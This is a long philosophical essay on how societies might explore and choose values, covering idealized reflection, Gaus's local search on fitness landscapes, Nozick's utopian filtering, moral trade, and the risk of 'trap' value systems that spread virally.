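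The ghosts' reports could be very useful. Suppose a society wants to give children much more freedom, and the ghosts have watched it try this in a thousand alternative histories. If the children grew up lonelier in 900 of them, a society that only wanted happier children would probably change its mind, and the decision would be nearly settled. But people who value both freedom and companionship would still have to decide how much loneliness was too much. The ghosts could tell them what they had decided, but another ghost civilization that began slightly differently might have decided otherwise.

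Carlsmith would readily defer to the ghosts at first. As they became stranger, he would trust them less, until he could no longer tell whether they had gone wrong or even what going wrong would mean. He could still choose to adopt their values, but he thinks this would be more like creating something than discovering it. So he treats the ghosts as advisers. He can consult as many civilizations as he likes, including ones that did not begin with him, but he must decide how far to follow each.

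Horne reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a person who can see all their possible ideal selves and picks one to put in charge. Horne's example is Greenie, who cares deeply about the environment and could become a marine biologist, a green investor or an eco-terrorist. It seems odd to let Greenie decide when she is less informed than any of her ideal selves. Horne replies that every candidate is already informed and coherent, so she can't choose one that rests on a factual error. The solution works only if Greenie would make a definite choice. Horne accepts that she still has no single answer if she would pick the biologist on Monday and the eco-terrorist on Friday.

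### Settling on a view early

In *Moral Anti-Realism* (2022), a summary of nine essays on metaethics, Lukas Gloor considers morality real but under-defined. He compares it to athletic fitness. Marathon runners and sprinters are both fit, and no further research will show which is fitter in the one correct sense. Someone who knows this can still train hard for marathons. Similarly, there may be several defensible ways to define "doing good" precisely, and a person can dedicate their life to one without thinking everyone else is confused.

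The last of the nine essays, *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, applies the term to people when nothing about them determines which values are theirs. This can be true to varying degrees and is often harmless. Someone with no settled view about fairness between galaxies, for example, can still decide what to do this year. It matters more when the lack of determinate values affects what people should do now, or when they would have reflected differently had they known that reflection might not give an answer.

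Gloor distinguishes open-minded reflection, in which people keep learning and avoid firm commitments, from conservative reflection, in which they protect some convictions. Purely open-minded reflection might never end, because people could keep waiting for the right answer to become obvious. More time, more facts and a cleverer adviser would not necessarily change what it feels like to wonder what to value.

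Even open-minded people have to make some commitments before they begin reflecting, because somebody has to design the reflection. Gloor asks why someone competent to design it should not settle some moral questions equally early. People have much more experience of kindness and cruelty than of designing virtual worlds for moral reflection.

He thinks settling early is reasonable for people who find themselves convinced and understand the alternatives well enough to argue for them as their supporters would. He thinks it is also reasonable for people who fear losing values they care about during reflection. But he rejects two other reasons for settling early: that without moral realism nobody can be wrong about their own values, and that a rational person must have a complete and precise set of goals. In his view, people who suspect that they misunderstand the options should keep reflecting.

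A commenter on the essay doubted that early convictions could be safe while people are so confused about matters such as consciousness, and when future technology might make them clever enough to think of better arguments. Gloor replied that by a conviction he meant little more than being very confident that one won't change one's mind, and that people occasionally do. This is a good defence of convictions that people can later abandon, but it does not cover a society that builds its convictions into institutions nobody can change.

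Past moral progress is a reason to expect more surprises, but Gloor points out that some people anticipated much of it. In the late eighteenth century, Jeremy Bentham opposed slavery and supported equal rights for women. Someone who had settled on his views on these subjects would have little to regret by today's standards. But defenders of slavery were settled in their views too, and people at the time could not compare the two sides by later standards.

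### Exploring as a way of becoming someone

If the order of experiences affects what people end up valuing, then choosing what to explore next partly determines the values they will use to judge it. Suppose a society has time for two long projects, one studying animal minds and the other developing new kinds of pleasure. If it studies animals first, it might come to see the pleasures as a distraction from helping animals. If it develops the pleasures first, it might value animals mainly as creatures that could share them. Even after completing both projects, the society's values could depend on which came first. This problem arises with only two projects, so it isn't caused by having too many possibilities to explore.

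The society has to trade off learning more against keeping the standpoint from which it wanted to learn. More computing power does not remove this trade-off. Simulations may reduce it, because simulated people can change while the people who sent them stay as they are. But the people who stay behind might have to change in some of the same ways before they could understand what the simulated people report.

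Groups have a further problem because members who want different futures will also want different ways of reflecting. If the 100 selves in the vote were 100 citizens, whoever picked the voting rule would in effect pick the winner. A government that started a long reflection by announcing neutral rules might already have decided much of the outcome.

### Replies from realists and subjectivists

Moral realists can accept that different processes give different answers without concluding that people have to create their values. If three clocks show different times, at least two of them are wrong. The philosopher David Enoch made a similar comparison in 2005 to argue against idealizing subjectivism. As Sobel reports it, Enoch pointed out that people repair a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be nothing to repair. Enoch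 argued that the usual reason for idealizing people's desires likewise assumes a truth about value that does not depend on those desires.

If realists are right, an unexplored trajectory may contain a truth that humanity will miss. A society might be doing something terribly wrong by mistreating its digital minds forever, even if every citizen were content and every favoured form of reflection approved. Realists can therefore answer Carlsmith's complaint about passivity, because it makes sense to try to conform to a standard if the standard exists. They can also answer the problem of indeterminacy about what is true. But realism helps much less in choosing a process of reflection, because realists have no independent way to check the results against the truth. They too must decide which reflections to trust, though on their view that decision can be wrong.

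Gloor accepts that the mere possibility of realism gives people without firm moral convictions a reason to keep exploring, since they have little to lose. But someone already devoted to reducing suffering would risk losing that commitment. Gloor argues that this person's reasons for caring, such as what suffering is like, would be the same whether or not realism were true. The possible loss therefore counts as much as the possible gain, and how much more the person should explore depends on how likely they think realism is.

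Subjectivists also have an answer to Enoch. Sobel compares idealizing to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean the person's palate between flavours and vary the order, so that toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. They are trying to give an accurate impression of each flavour, and they can do so without a prior view about which one the person ought to prefer. In the same way, a desire based on a false picture of something is not really a desire for that thing. This explains why Alfred should learn what Doggo is and why a blow to the head doesn't count as idealizing. So the choice of process is not wholly arbitrary. But Harriet could have an accurate picture of everything and still be torn between cruelty and kindness.

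A subjectivist can add that agreement among most reasonable processes has enough authority to settle what to value. It can settle clear cases without settling every case, just as some people are definitely bald even though the word "bald" has no exact boundary. Carlsmith concedes much of this. Hardly any plausible ideal version of him would want to spend its life eating bricks or torturing cats, and he thinks that doing so would be a real mistake for him. In the example of the vote, all three rules would reject a fourth future that every self ranked last.

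This approach resolves the indeterminacy wherever the processes agree. It also makes the circularity harmless in those cases, because it doesn't matter which process one starts from. It can't settle the choice between the familiar, adventurous and blissful futures. The result also depends on who lists the reasonable processes, since anyone could create a majority by adding a thousand slight variations of their favourite.

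Agreement doesn't answer the complaint about passivity either, because Carlsmith thinks a person may reject what his ideal selves want even when they all agree. This freedom is reassuring in the case of Voldemort, but less so for the abolitionist of 1800 who is disgusted by interracial marriage. Suppose every reasonable way of reflecting would rid him of the disgust. Realists could say he is wrong to keep it, and so could subjectivists who accept the authority of agreement. Carlsmith can say the man is ignoring excellent advisers, but has to leave the decision to him.

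## The view that search should be local and divided among communities

People who have to choose their values without a complete survey can start from the society they live in, which they know best. They can usually guess what would happen if it changed one of its rules, but can hardly guess what life would be like if it changed a hundred. Gerald Gaus used this difference to argue for local search in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He accepted that there are far too many possible societies to examine, and argued that people should make improvements they can judge instead of being guided by a picture of the perfect society. He thought they could do this best in what he called an Open Society, where people with very different ideas of justice live under shared rules and remain free to experiment.

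Gaus wrote about the justice of institutions, but much of his argument applies to values too, because both have many parts that affect one another.

### A sure gain or a distant ideal

Gaus describes societies using a simple scheme from Scott Page, who studies complex systems. In each area of life, a society can leave decisions to markets, to officials or to a vote. Ten areas allow 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. Gaus's own example has four areas (public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs), which allow 81 combinations.

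Suppose officials now decide about public goods and markets handle the rest. A group of democratic socialists wants voters to decide about everything except private goods. They give that ideal a score of 100 for justice and the present society 50. If voters took over decisions about public goods, the society would be one step closer to the ideal, but its score might fall to 40 because the rich could use their wealth to sway the votes. If officials took over decisions about incomes instead, the score might rise to 60, but this would also create a powerful class of experts and move the society further from the ideal.

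Gaus calls this dilemma the Choice. The socialists can have a fairly certain gain of 10, or accept a loss of 10 on the way to a possible gain of 50. If failure would leave them at 40, the larger plan has the better expected score only when its chance of success is above one in three.

They also have to guess the score of 100. Gaus argues that nobody knows how a society would work if, say, markets supplied its roads, officials handed out private goods and voters set incomes. He expects that people who got close to their ideal would learn so much on the way that they would no longer want it. As evidence that institutions interact, he cites the fieldwork of Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who stressed that the rules of real institutions depend strongly on one another and on local conditions. Changing one rule can lead to very different results.

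People can sometimes pursue a distant goal through small steps whose effects they can roughly foresee. In 1787 British abolitionists decided to campaign against the slave trade and leave slavery itself for later. They could roughly foresee the effects of this smaller step, and they chose it because they ultimately wanted to end slavery.

### A landscape with 50,000 peaks

Gaus relies on a model that Stuart Kauffman developed to study genes. In the model, an organism has some number of genes, each in one of two states. Each gene's contribution to the organism's fitness depends on its own state and on the states of a certain number of others. Researchers picture the result as a landscape in which similar arrangements of genes lie side by side and better ones are higher. A peak is an arrangement that no single change can improve.

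If 20 features don't affect one another, the landscape has one peak. A society could settle each feature separately and reach the best arrangement in at most 20 changes.

If every feature affects every other, changing one alters what all of them contribute, so an arrangement's value is unrelated to its neighbours' values. An arrangement is then as likely as any of its 20 neighbours to be the best of the group, so one arrangement in 21 is a peak. That makes about 50,000 peaks among the roughly one million (2^20) arrangements. A society that started at random and always made the best single change would get stuck after fewer than two changes on average.

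A search that gets stuck on a peak has still done fairly well. A peak is the best of 21 arrangements, so the average peak is better than about 95% of the million possible arrangements. But the best arrangement overall might still be far better.

A society could escape from most peaks by considering bigger changes. If it could change up to two features at once, only about 5,000 arrangements would still be dead ends, but it would have to judge 210 alternatives. If it could change up to four, about 170 would still be dead ends, but it would have to judge 6,195 alternatives. The larger the change, the less experience it would have to go on.

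Wiens (2017), in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, explains that Gaus's argument depends on how much the features of a society interact. If the landscape has one peak, people can reach it without knowing where it is. If every feature affects every other, even a small step has unpredictable results. People need to know where the ideal is only in intermediate cases, where nearby societies are somewhat alike but a climb can still end on the wrong peak. Local search has a similar limit, because closeness to what already works is a useful guide only if neighbouring societies tend to resemble each other. Small changes in values often have modest effects, which suggests that real societies are somewhere in the middle, though nobody has measured where.

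People with different outlooks can help one another off a peak. Suppose ten groups each consider 20 changes that the other groups have overlooked. Only about 5,200 of the million arrangements would leave all ten groups stuck, instead of 50,000. Gaus takes this idea from Page and the economist Lu Hong, but adds that a change that looks small to one group can look large to another, which then can't tell whether it would be an improvement. As Wiens summarises the argument, greater diversity improves a society's knowledge of its options but makes it harder for people to agree about which options are close and which is best. Gaus concludes that free and diverse societies will never agree on an ideal and will do better if they stop trying to.

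### Simulating the two strategies

*Pursuing social progress* (Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens, 2026) uses a computer simulation to compare piecemeal improvement with the pursuit of an ideal. It represents possible societies as squares on a 33-by-33 grid. Neighbouring squares differ slightly in two features, such as how widely people share political power and how centralised the economy is. The computer gives each square a value, so that the grid has between 1 and 19 peaks and values change gradually between neighbours.

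Simulated problem-solvers move to the best of the eight surrounding squares and stop when none is better than their own. Ideal-seekers know where the highest peak is and move to the best of the three surrounding squares closest to it, even if that square is worse than their own. The researchers placed 250 of each type at random on each of 5,000 landscapes. In a second experiment, they removed between 3% and 39% of the squares to represent societies that could not exist in practice.

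| | Problem-solvers | Ideal-seekers |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the ideal, no squares removed | 35% | 100% |
| Average final value, as a share of the ideal's | 73% | 100% |
| Steps that make things worse | 0% | 17% |
| Reach the ideal, some squares removed | 31% | 67% |
| Average final value, as a share of the ideal's | 70% | 79% |
| Steps that make things worse | 0% | 19% |
| End up worse off than they began | 0% | 6% |

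If each step takes a generation, about one generation in six of ideal-seekers in the first experiment would live through a decline, and about one in eight would live in a worse society than the first generation did. Obstacles make pursuing an ideal much riskier. With 6% of the squares missing, 98% of ideal-seekers reached the ideal, but with about a third missing, only 39% did. Those who failed ended with about 37% of the ideal's value on average, while problem-solvers who fell short ended with about 56%.

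With more peaks, problem-solvers were less likely to reach the ideal, but their average final value was higher. With a single peak, 54% reached the ideal and the average final value was 59%. With nine or more, about 29% reached the ideal and the average was about 78%. Many landscapes with one peak had large flat areas where problem-solvers stopped because no step was an improvement.

Neither experiment tests what happens when people are wrong about the ideal. Ideal-seekers can judge only the squares around them, but they always know where the highest peak is, and Hankins and colleagues call their first experiment extremely generous to them. The average starting square was worth about 24% of the ideal, so ideal-seekers who headed for a randomly chosen wrong square would end up with about that much on average. As a rough estimate, they would have to be right about the ideal at least 64% of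 the time to beat the problem-solvers' 73%. If their mistaken ideals were typically worth 50%, they would need to be right only about 46% of the time.

Even 46% is a demanding requirement for values. Most past generations' pictures of a perfect society included something their descendants found appalling, which supports Gaus. But the estimate assumes that people can tell whether each small step is an improvement, and John Newton could not see that the slave trade was wrong while he took part in it.

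### Where the heights come from

David Wiens, who worked on the simulation, had earlier warned that the landscape comparison shows people how to reach high ground once they know how high everything is, but gives them almost no help in finding that out. Gaus's model gives each society a score for justice. Wiens compares this to the Human Development Index, which scores each country by its life expectancy, education and income before anyone compares it with other countries. He thinks political philosophers usually start by comparing possible societies with one another.

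Gaus replied that the landscape had begun as a metaphor but was now a formal model. Game theory grew out of war games in a similar way, and mathematicians can now call someone a player without thinking about board games. This answers people who dismiss the landscape as a figure of speech, but not Wiens, who says that his point applies to formal models too.

The objection is more serious for values than for institutions. A society that reforms its tax system can judge the result by the values it had before, but one that changes its values will judge the next step by the new ones. It could take a hundred steps, each an improvement by the standards of the people who took it, and arrive at values that the first generation would have hated. It could even end up back where it started. Local search guards against large mistakes at any one step, but small mistakes can still add up.

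Wiens also argues that the Open Society is itself an ideal. In Gaus's account, people may do whatever no rule forbids, each person has areas such as conscience and property in which others may not interfere, and markets handle much of the exchange. Gaus prefers the first feature to a rule that people may do only what is expressly permitted, because it leaves more room for experiments. Wiens points out that this is the usual method of ideal theorists, who make assumptions about how the world works and then look for the best society that fits them. Someone who cared more about obeying God's law than about experiments would choose differently, so a framework for exploring values already favours some of them.

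Stone (2020), in *Ideal Theory*, objects that Gaus's model matches no contemporary theory of justice. If so, Gaus's book challenges other philosophers less than he thought. But the objection doesn't weaken the case for local search, which depends on people's ignorance of distant societies and not on whether any philosopher holds the view Gaus attacks.

### Many experiments at once

A single society that explores locally will probably end up on one peak and never see the others. Several societies could explore different parts of the landscape and learn from each other. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that people should be free to try different ways of living as long as they don't harm others. He said that customs reflect what earlier people learned from experience, but that their experience may have been narrow, or they may have been very different from the people who follow those customs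 now. Mill thought that Europe owed its progress to the variety of its peoples, and he feared that public opinion was making them all alike.

Robert Nozick developed a similar idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked readers to describe the one kind of society that would be best for Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso, Moses and many others, and expected them to find that they couldn't. He then distinguished designing a good society, which means working out what it should be like and building it, from filtering, which means starting with many candidates and eliminating the bad ones. In his version of filtering, anyone may found a community and try to attract members. Members can change the community or leave, and communities that nobody wants to live in disappear.

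Filtering out bad ways of life requires less knowledge than designing good ones, because people can often tell that a way of life is making them miserable without being able to describe a better one. Designers can still propose ways of life for others to try. But people can only choose among the ones that somebody proposes.

Kauffman's model shows how much dividing the search could help. Suppose a thousand communities start from random arrangements of the 20 interacting features, and each improves until it gets stuck. Together they would consider about 50,000 of the million arrangements, and the best one they found would almost certainly be among the top hundred. If they started from the same arrangement and followed the same rule, they would all stop at the same peak, so together they would find no more than one community would alone.

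In a larger space, where all 200 questions in the earlier count interacted, the thousand communities would consider about half a million value systems. The best of these would probably beat more than 99.999% of all value systems, but about 3 × 10^54 better ones would remain undiscovered. Dividing the search also saves time. Living by a million value systems for a generation each would take one community 30 million years, but a thousand communities could do it in 30,000.

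Communities can also learn the wrong lesson from one another. If customs depend on each other, one that works well in one place may do harm in another that lacks the rest. China avoided much of this problem under Deng Xiaoping by trying out market rules in Shenzhen and a few other areas from 1980, then extending some of them to fourteen coastal cities in 1984. But economic rules are easier to test than values, because officials who disagreed about a great deal could all see that Shenzhen was getting richer.

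### A morally exploratory world

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill drew on Mill's argument when he called for a morally exploratory world. According to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, he wants free migration between societies, and free speech so that better ideas can spread. He also supports charter cities, which have their own laws. In a passage quoted in Quillette's *the problem with longtermism* (2022), he imagines Marxist, environmentalist and anarchist charter cities, and says that people could learn from experience which produces the best society.

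Some critics think he pays too little attention to politics. *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* complains that the only political experiment he mentions with approval is Deng's. Schliesser argues that cultural diversity lasts only where institutions protect it, including from empires. This criticism is fair, because a small community can't explore for long if a powerful neighbour may annex it, and its members are free to leave only if somebody keeps its borders open.

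MacAskill says that if some values are going to lock in anyway, people should push for open-minded and exploratory ones (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023). That would be much safer than locking in a narrow creed, but a society permanently committed to exploring could never fully act on what it found.

MacAskill has since proposed a goal between a fixed ideal and piecemeal improvement. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines viatopia as a halfway stage from which society is heading for a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. He compares it to the education of a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do in life. The long reflection is one version of viatopia, but there could be others. He suggests that a viatopia might have material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, and ways of making decisions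 that let better arguments win over time. Another description, quoted in *why viatopia is important*, is of a society where many moral points of view can flourish.

MacAskill agrees with Gaus that people should not aim at a detailed utopia, since past utopias look dreadful to later generations. But he doubts that solving one urgent problem at a time will be enough if companies build AI far more capable than any human. Many large problems would then arise at once, and people would need some idea of their destination to decide which to tackle first.

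Gaus's objection still partly applies to viatopia. Nobody has seen a society in which better arguments reliably win, so people would have to judge it from a distance. Forethought also wants a viatopia to keep a wide variety of futures open and to have structures that nobody can easily overturn. These aims can conflict, because some of the futures may require different structures.

In a separate essay, MacAskill suggests that once there are enough similar lives, each extra one adds less and less value, which would make a varied future better than trillions of copies of one excellent life. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* replies that he misunderstands why variety matters and still assumes that a theorist can derive the best future. Mill argued that people would need variety even if a single way of life were best for everyone, because they don't yet know which one it is.

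### Ways of life that exclude each other

Isaiah Berlin denied that all good things can exist together. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he argued that liberty, equality and other genuine goods can conflict, and that people who choose one may lose something valuable. He also thought Machiavelli had shown, perhaps unintentionally, that nobody can fully combine Christian humility with the pride and ruthlessness that a strong republic needs.

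If Berlin is right, there may be no single best set of values to find. Hankins and colleagues acknowledge that without some way of combining different measures of value, people might be unable to identify one ideal. This strengthens the case for dividing the search, because each community could preserve a good that the others had to give up, just as a monastery and a port city can each be excellent in ways that the other can't.

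But some ways of life exclude each other even in separate communities. Nomads who follow their herds can't share a plain with farmers who fence it. No town can find out by itself what a world without nuclear weapons would be like, or how human beings would change if everyone enhanced their children's intelligence. Testing values like these would take the whole world, so humanity can run only one such experiment at a time.

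### What spreads and what is good

Farmers displaced most hunter-gatherers. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses this as its main historical example of a change that nobody chose. Farming produced more food from the same land, so farmers became more numerous and tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, so the competition favoured the ability to hold land over a good life for the people on it.

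Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition leads the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. A world government could prevent this, as could strong cooperation between states or defence becoming much easier than attack, which would let communities ignore their rivals. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when none of the three appears, its probability is at least the chance that none appears. Someone who gave each an even chance, supposing that the others had failed, would have to accept a probability of at least 12.5%.

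Assadi notes that competition seems fairly weak now. Most people have far more wealth than they need to survive, and technology changes too fast for any one set of practices to take over, though either condition could end.

Differences in birth rates can have the same effect without any fighting. North America had about 5,000 Amish in 1900 and has roughly 400,000 today, because they have large families and most of their children stay. At that rate, they would outnumber the world's present population in about 300 years. Some of this growth may be due to a way of life that suits them, but very few outsiders have joined.

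Nozick's filter is supposed to avoid this problem by relying on where people choose to live, but it can still reject communities for the wrong reason. Israeli kibbutzim traditionally shared income equally, and the economist Ran Abramitzky found that their more educated and skilled members were more likely to leave. An equal community can collapse this way even if most of its members would be happiest living there, because it needs to keep its best earners, who have the most to gain by leaving.

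Hanson worries that cultures now face too little selection. In essays on what he calls cultural drift, he argues that the world once had many small cultures, and that war, famine and disease often destroyed those with harmful customs. Today's few large cultures change quickly and rarely die, so harmful customs can build up unnoticed. He gives falling birth rates as an example. By "harmful" he mainly means bad for a culture's survival, which isn't the same as bad for its members. But his point about the number of cultures holds for any standard, because a world with only a few cultures tries only a few things.

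The survey evidence that countries' values have diverged suggests that cultures are not merging in every respect. Hanson could answer that countries have increasingly similar schools, laws and professional opinion, even if their people disagree about obedience or divorce.

Whether close contact between communities helps or harms the search is also unclear. David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) simulated a hundred people who explored one of Kauffman's landscapes and copied any contact who was doing better. Closely connected groups improved faster at first, but loosely connected ones found better solutions in the end because they kept more variety for longer. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) gave groups of 16 real people a search problem with several peaks, and the better-connected groups did better. Unlike Lazer and Friedman's simulated people, the real people explored more or less depending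 on what others had found. Neither study involved a search for values, where close contact might also pressure people to conform.

### Who pays for failed experiments

Quillette objects to using cities full of people as laboratories for almost every imaginable society, because a city is not a blank space for enlightened planners to organise as they please. The objection is weaker when adults have chosen to move there and can leave. Mill took this view of the Mormons in Utah. He strongly disapproved of polygamy but opposed using force to end it, provided the Mormons did not attack others and anyone who was unhappy could leave.

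Children do not choose the community they grow up in. Most kibbutzim used to have children sleep in communal houses, away from their parents. In 1994 Abraham Sagi and colleagues reported that 48% of the infants who slept there were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 80% of kibbutz infants who slept at home. The study was small, with fewer than 50 infants, but it agreed with many parents' own experience, and by the end of the 1990s the kibbutzim had given up the practice. The search worked in that the communities found the practice harmful and stopped it, but only after several generations of children had been raised that way.

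Children also need to know that other ways of life exist before they can choose to leave, so a community can make leaving hard without confining anyone. Nozick thought that communities should somehow have to tell them, but admitted that some communities would consider it essential not to. The United States Supreme Court faced such a case in 1972, when it allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen.

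Ordinary societies also impose untested customs on children, though people rarely call this an experiment. Parents in eighteenth-century Britain raised their sons to see nothing wrong in the slave trade. A fair assessment would therefore compare the harm that new communities do with the harm done by the customs they might help to replace. But the people harmed by a new community may not be the ones who benefit when an old custom ends, and communities that learn from a failed experiment might reasonably owe something to those who grew up in it.

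### Trading between communities

A community that discovers something important about values may fail to persuade the others, but it could still change how they behave by offering them something in return. Toby Ord described such bargains in *Moral Trade* (2015). In one of his examples, a vegetarian gives part of her income to fight poverty, and in exchange someone who cares more about poverty stops eating meat. Both think the world is better as a result, though neither has changed the other's mind.

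In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how far trade and compromise between groups with very different moral views could take humanity towards a near-best future if those views converge only partly. If trade and compromise could take humanity most of the way there, only a few communities would need to find the best values.

Whether trade can spread the benefits of a rare discovery depends on how expensive the changes are. Suppose one community in a hundred comes to believe that the suffering of farmed fish matters greatly. Each community has an income of 1,000, and treating fish well would cost each of the other 99 communities 2. The convinced community could compensate them all with 198, about a fifth of its income. If the change cost each of them 20, it would need 1,980, almost twice its income. Trade can therefore change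 practices that most people hardly care about, but it can do little about practices that are central to how everyone else lives.

Payment can also encourage the thing it is meant to stop. If communities learn that they can be paid to close fish farms, some may build farms, or threaten to, just to get the money. The convinced community might then be worse off than if it had never offered to trade.

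Bargains also require trust. Ord pointed out that each side has to believe the other will keep its promise and would not have done the same thing anyway. In 1817 Spain promised to end its slave trade by 1820 in return for £400,000 from Britain, but slave traders kept landing captives in Cuba until the 1860s, often with the help of Spanish officials.

Those with the most at stake may have no part in the bargain. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies, Parliament voted £20 million to compensate slaveowners. The people they had enslaved got nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners for several years as unpaid "apprentices". Fish and people not yet born can't bargain at all.

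Trade also serves whatever values the parties hold when they make the agreement. In 1713, a century before Britain paid Spain to give up the slave trade, the same two governments agreed to give Britain the right to supply Spain's American colonies with slaves for thirty years. Both were satisfied with the agreement, and if they had been able to make it permanent, later generations who thought it monstrous could not have ended it.

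## Whether exploring can trap the explorer

Many past mistakes about values ended because people changed their minds, or died and left the decision to others. In 1750, for example, Britain gave up its contract to supply Spanish America with slaves, and later governments were free to think differently about the trade. Exploring would be far more dangerous if considering some value systems were enough to make people adopt them for good. Unlimited time and computing power would not remove this danger, since people who explored more would come across such value systems more often.

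### Good value systems and traps

*Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI*, a January 2024 memo by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI do what people intend, describes the problem. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual work a human can, and memetic threats are harmful ideas that spread well. The researcher imagines that humanity has a superintelligent AI on its side and is about to settle other star systems. People would still need to reflect on their values, and the researcher thinks they could easily do it badly enough to cause a catastrophe.

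The memo defines its terms using an imaginary "perfect" process of reflection, in which nothing goes wrong. A value system is good for a person if it is at least half as good as the one they would reach through the perfect process, and bad if it is at most 1% as good. It is viral if merely considering it gives the person a more than 50% chance of permanently adopting it. A trap is a value system that is both viral and bad.

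The author sets humanity two goals. Thorough exploration means that within a billion years, most people have considered a value system that is good for them, whether or not they adopted it. Trap avoidance means that fewer than half of those people have also considered a trap.

To explore thoroughly, people need something like a duty to listen whenever someone proposes a value system that might be much better than their own. But they must also refuse to listen to some proposals if they are to avoid traps, and they would have to know which ones before considering them. They can't just avoid everything persuasive, because the author expects the best value systems to be viral too, given that it is generally easier to convince people of truths than of falsehoods.

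The author gives several reasons to think that viral value systems exist. One can easily imagine a value system whose followers believe they must never consider any other. Followers today would sometimes break such a rule, but technology for controlling minds could make them keep it. Christianity and Islam have billions of followers, partly because of their believers' power but also, the author thinks, because the ideas themselves spread well. An AI could also test ideas on simulated people and refine the ones that caught on. Defences against such ideas would improve too, and the author doesn't know whether they would be enough.

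Viral value systems might all be good, but the author expects at most a weak link between how well ideas spread and how good they are. The author thinks history's most viral ideas have an "okay but not great track record".

The definitions do not count some large losses as traps. A viral value system 20% as good as the perfect one would not be a trap, although adopting it would lose 80% of the possible value. The perfect process is also hard to define. If Carlsmith is right that different ideal versions of one person can have different values, the same value system could be a trap by one version's standards and good by another's.

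### How much exploring is too much

To illustrate the conflict with invented figures, suppose a person considers n value systems, and whether each is good, a trap, or neither is independent of the others. Each has a chance g = 1% of being good and a chance t = 0.5% of being a trap, and is otherwise neither.

The chance that the person has met no trap is (1 − t)^n. This includes the cases in which they have met nothing good either, which have a chance of (1 − t − g)^n. The chance of having met a good value system and no trap is therefore:

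(1 − t)^n − (1 − t − g)^n

| Value systems considered | A good one and no trap | At least one trap | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31% | 22% | 47% |
| 109 | 39% | 42% | 19% |
| 200 | 32% | 63% | 5% |
| 500 | 8% | 92% | under 0.1% |

The chance of success peaks near 39% after trying about 109 value systems and then falls. Screening out half of the traps beforehand would raise the peak to about 54%, reached after about 160. The height of the peak depends almost entirely on how common traps are compared with good value systems. If both were ten times rarer, the peak would still be about 39%, but reaching it would take about 1,100 trials. A peak of about 90% would require about fifty good value systems for every trap.

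If everyone considered the same number of value systems, humanity would meet both of the memo's goals at any number from 69 to 138. People with a billion years and a duty to listen would exceed 138 almost immediately.

An explorer who could recognise a good value system and stop at the first one would do better. The chance of meeting a good one before a trap is g/(g + t), or two in three. But an explorer who could reliably recognise good value systems would already have solved much of the problem.

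The assumption of independent draws is probably too optimistic. People who adopt a viral value system try to spread it, so others would meet it more often than by chance. On the other hand, the table counts every meeting with a trap as a failure, while the memo's definition requires only that a trap catch more than half of those who consider it. If traps caught just half, the chance of meeting a good value system without getting caught would peak at 54%, the same as with screening.

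Refusing to explore isn't safe either. MacAskill (2025) suggests in *Better Futures* that even if humanity survives this century, the future will probably be less than a tenth as good as it could be. If so, people who keep their present values to avoid traps could still miss out on most of the value the future could have.

### Experiences that change the judge

Living by a value system may be enough to trap someone, even if they could have resisted it when they first heard of it. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) imagines a person who has one chance to become a vampire. All of the person's friends have already become vampires. They say they love it and would never go back, but they can't explain why to a human. Paul thinks relying on their testimony alone would be suspect, because their preferences are now those of vampires.

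In Paul's terms, quoted in *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman 2015), becoming a vampire would be both epistemically transformative, like tasting durian for the first time, and personally transformative, like falling in love. The person couldn't know beforehand what being a vampire is like, or count on having the same standards afterwards.

Ordinary choices can have this effect too. According to *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021), many parents come to prefer that they had the particular child they did. Nobody could have held that preference before the child existed.

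The approval of people who have changed in this way may be weak evidence that their new life is good. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of vampires would approve of their new life if it were good, and 90% would approve even if it were bad. Someone who thinks the two equally likely, and then hears one randomly chosen vampire approve, should raise their estimate that the life is good from 50% to only about 51%. A vampire's regret would be more informative, because it would be twice as likely if the life were bad (10%) as if it were good (5%).

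Many philosophers think people can know more in advance than Paul allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Elizabeth Harman's suggestion that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence about parenthood. Others imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks into it a good but indescribable experience. It seems rational to look without knowing what one will see. The example is convincing if the box only gives people pleasure, but if it also changed what they considered good, their praise would not be enough to show that looking is rational.

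Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person facing such a choice should combine the preferences of their past, present and future selves, giving each some weight. Paul objects that this treats one's future selves like other people. The proposal also has trouble with traps, because if a trap gave people long lives and made them extremely satisfied with their new values, their many future selves could outweigh the present one.

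Paul has also applied her ideas to religion. In Blanchard and Paul's *Transformative Experience and the Problem of Religious Disagreement*, a believer tells a sceptic that he must take up religious practice and open himself to submission to judge the case for God fairly. The sceptic is willing to read arguments, but fears that, whether or not God exists, the practice would turn him into someone whose values he now rejects. Blanchard and Paul think that he may reasonably refuse, and that a believer may reasonably refuse to try the sceptic's way of life for the same reason.

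Paul (2021) argues in *The Paradox of Empathy* that anyone committed to the truth should be open to new evidence, but that being open to some kinds of evidence risks mental corruption. Her argument can be used to defend bad values as well as good ones. John Newton could have refused to live among the people he enslaved on the grounds that their company might change his values, even though it might well have changed them for the better.

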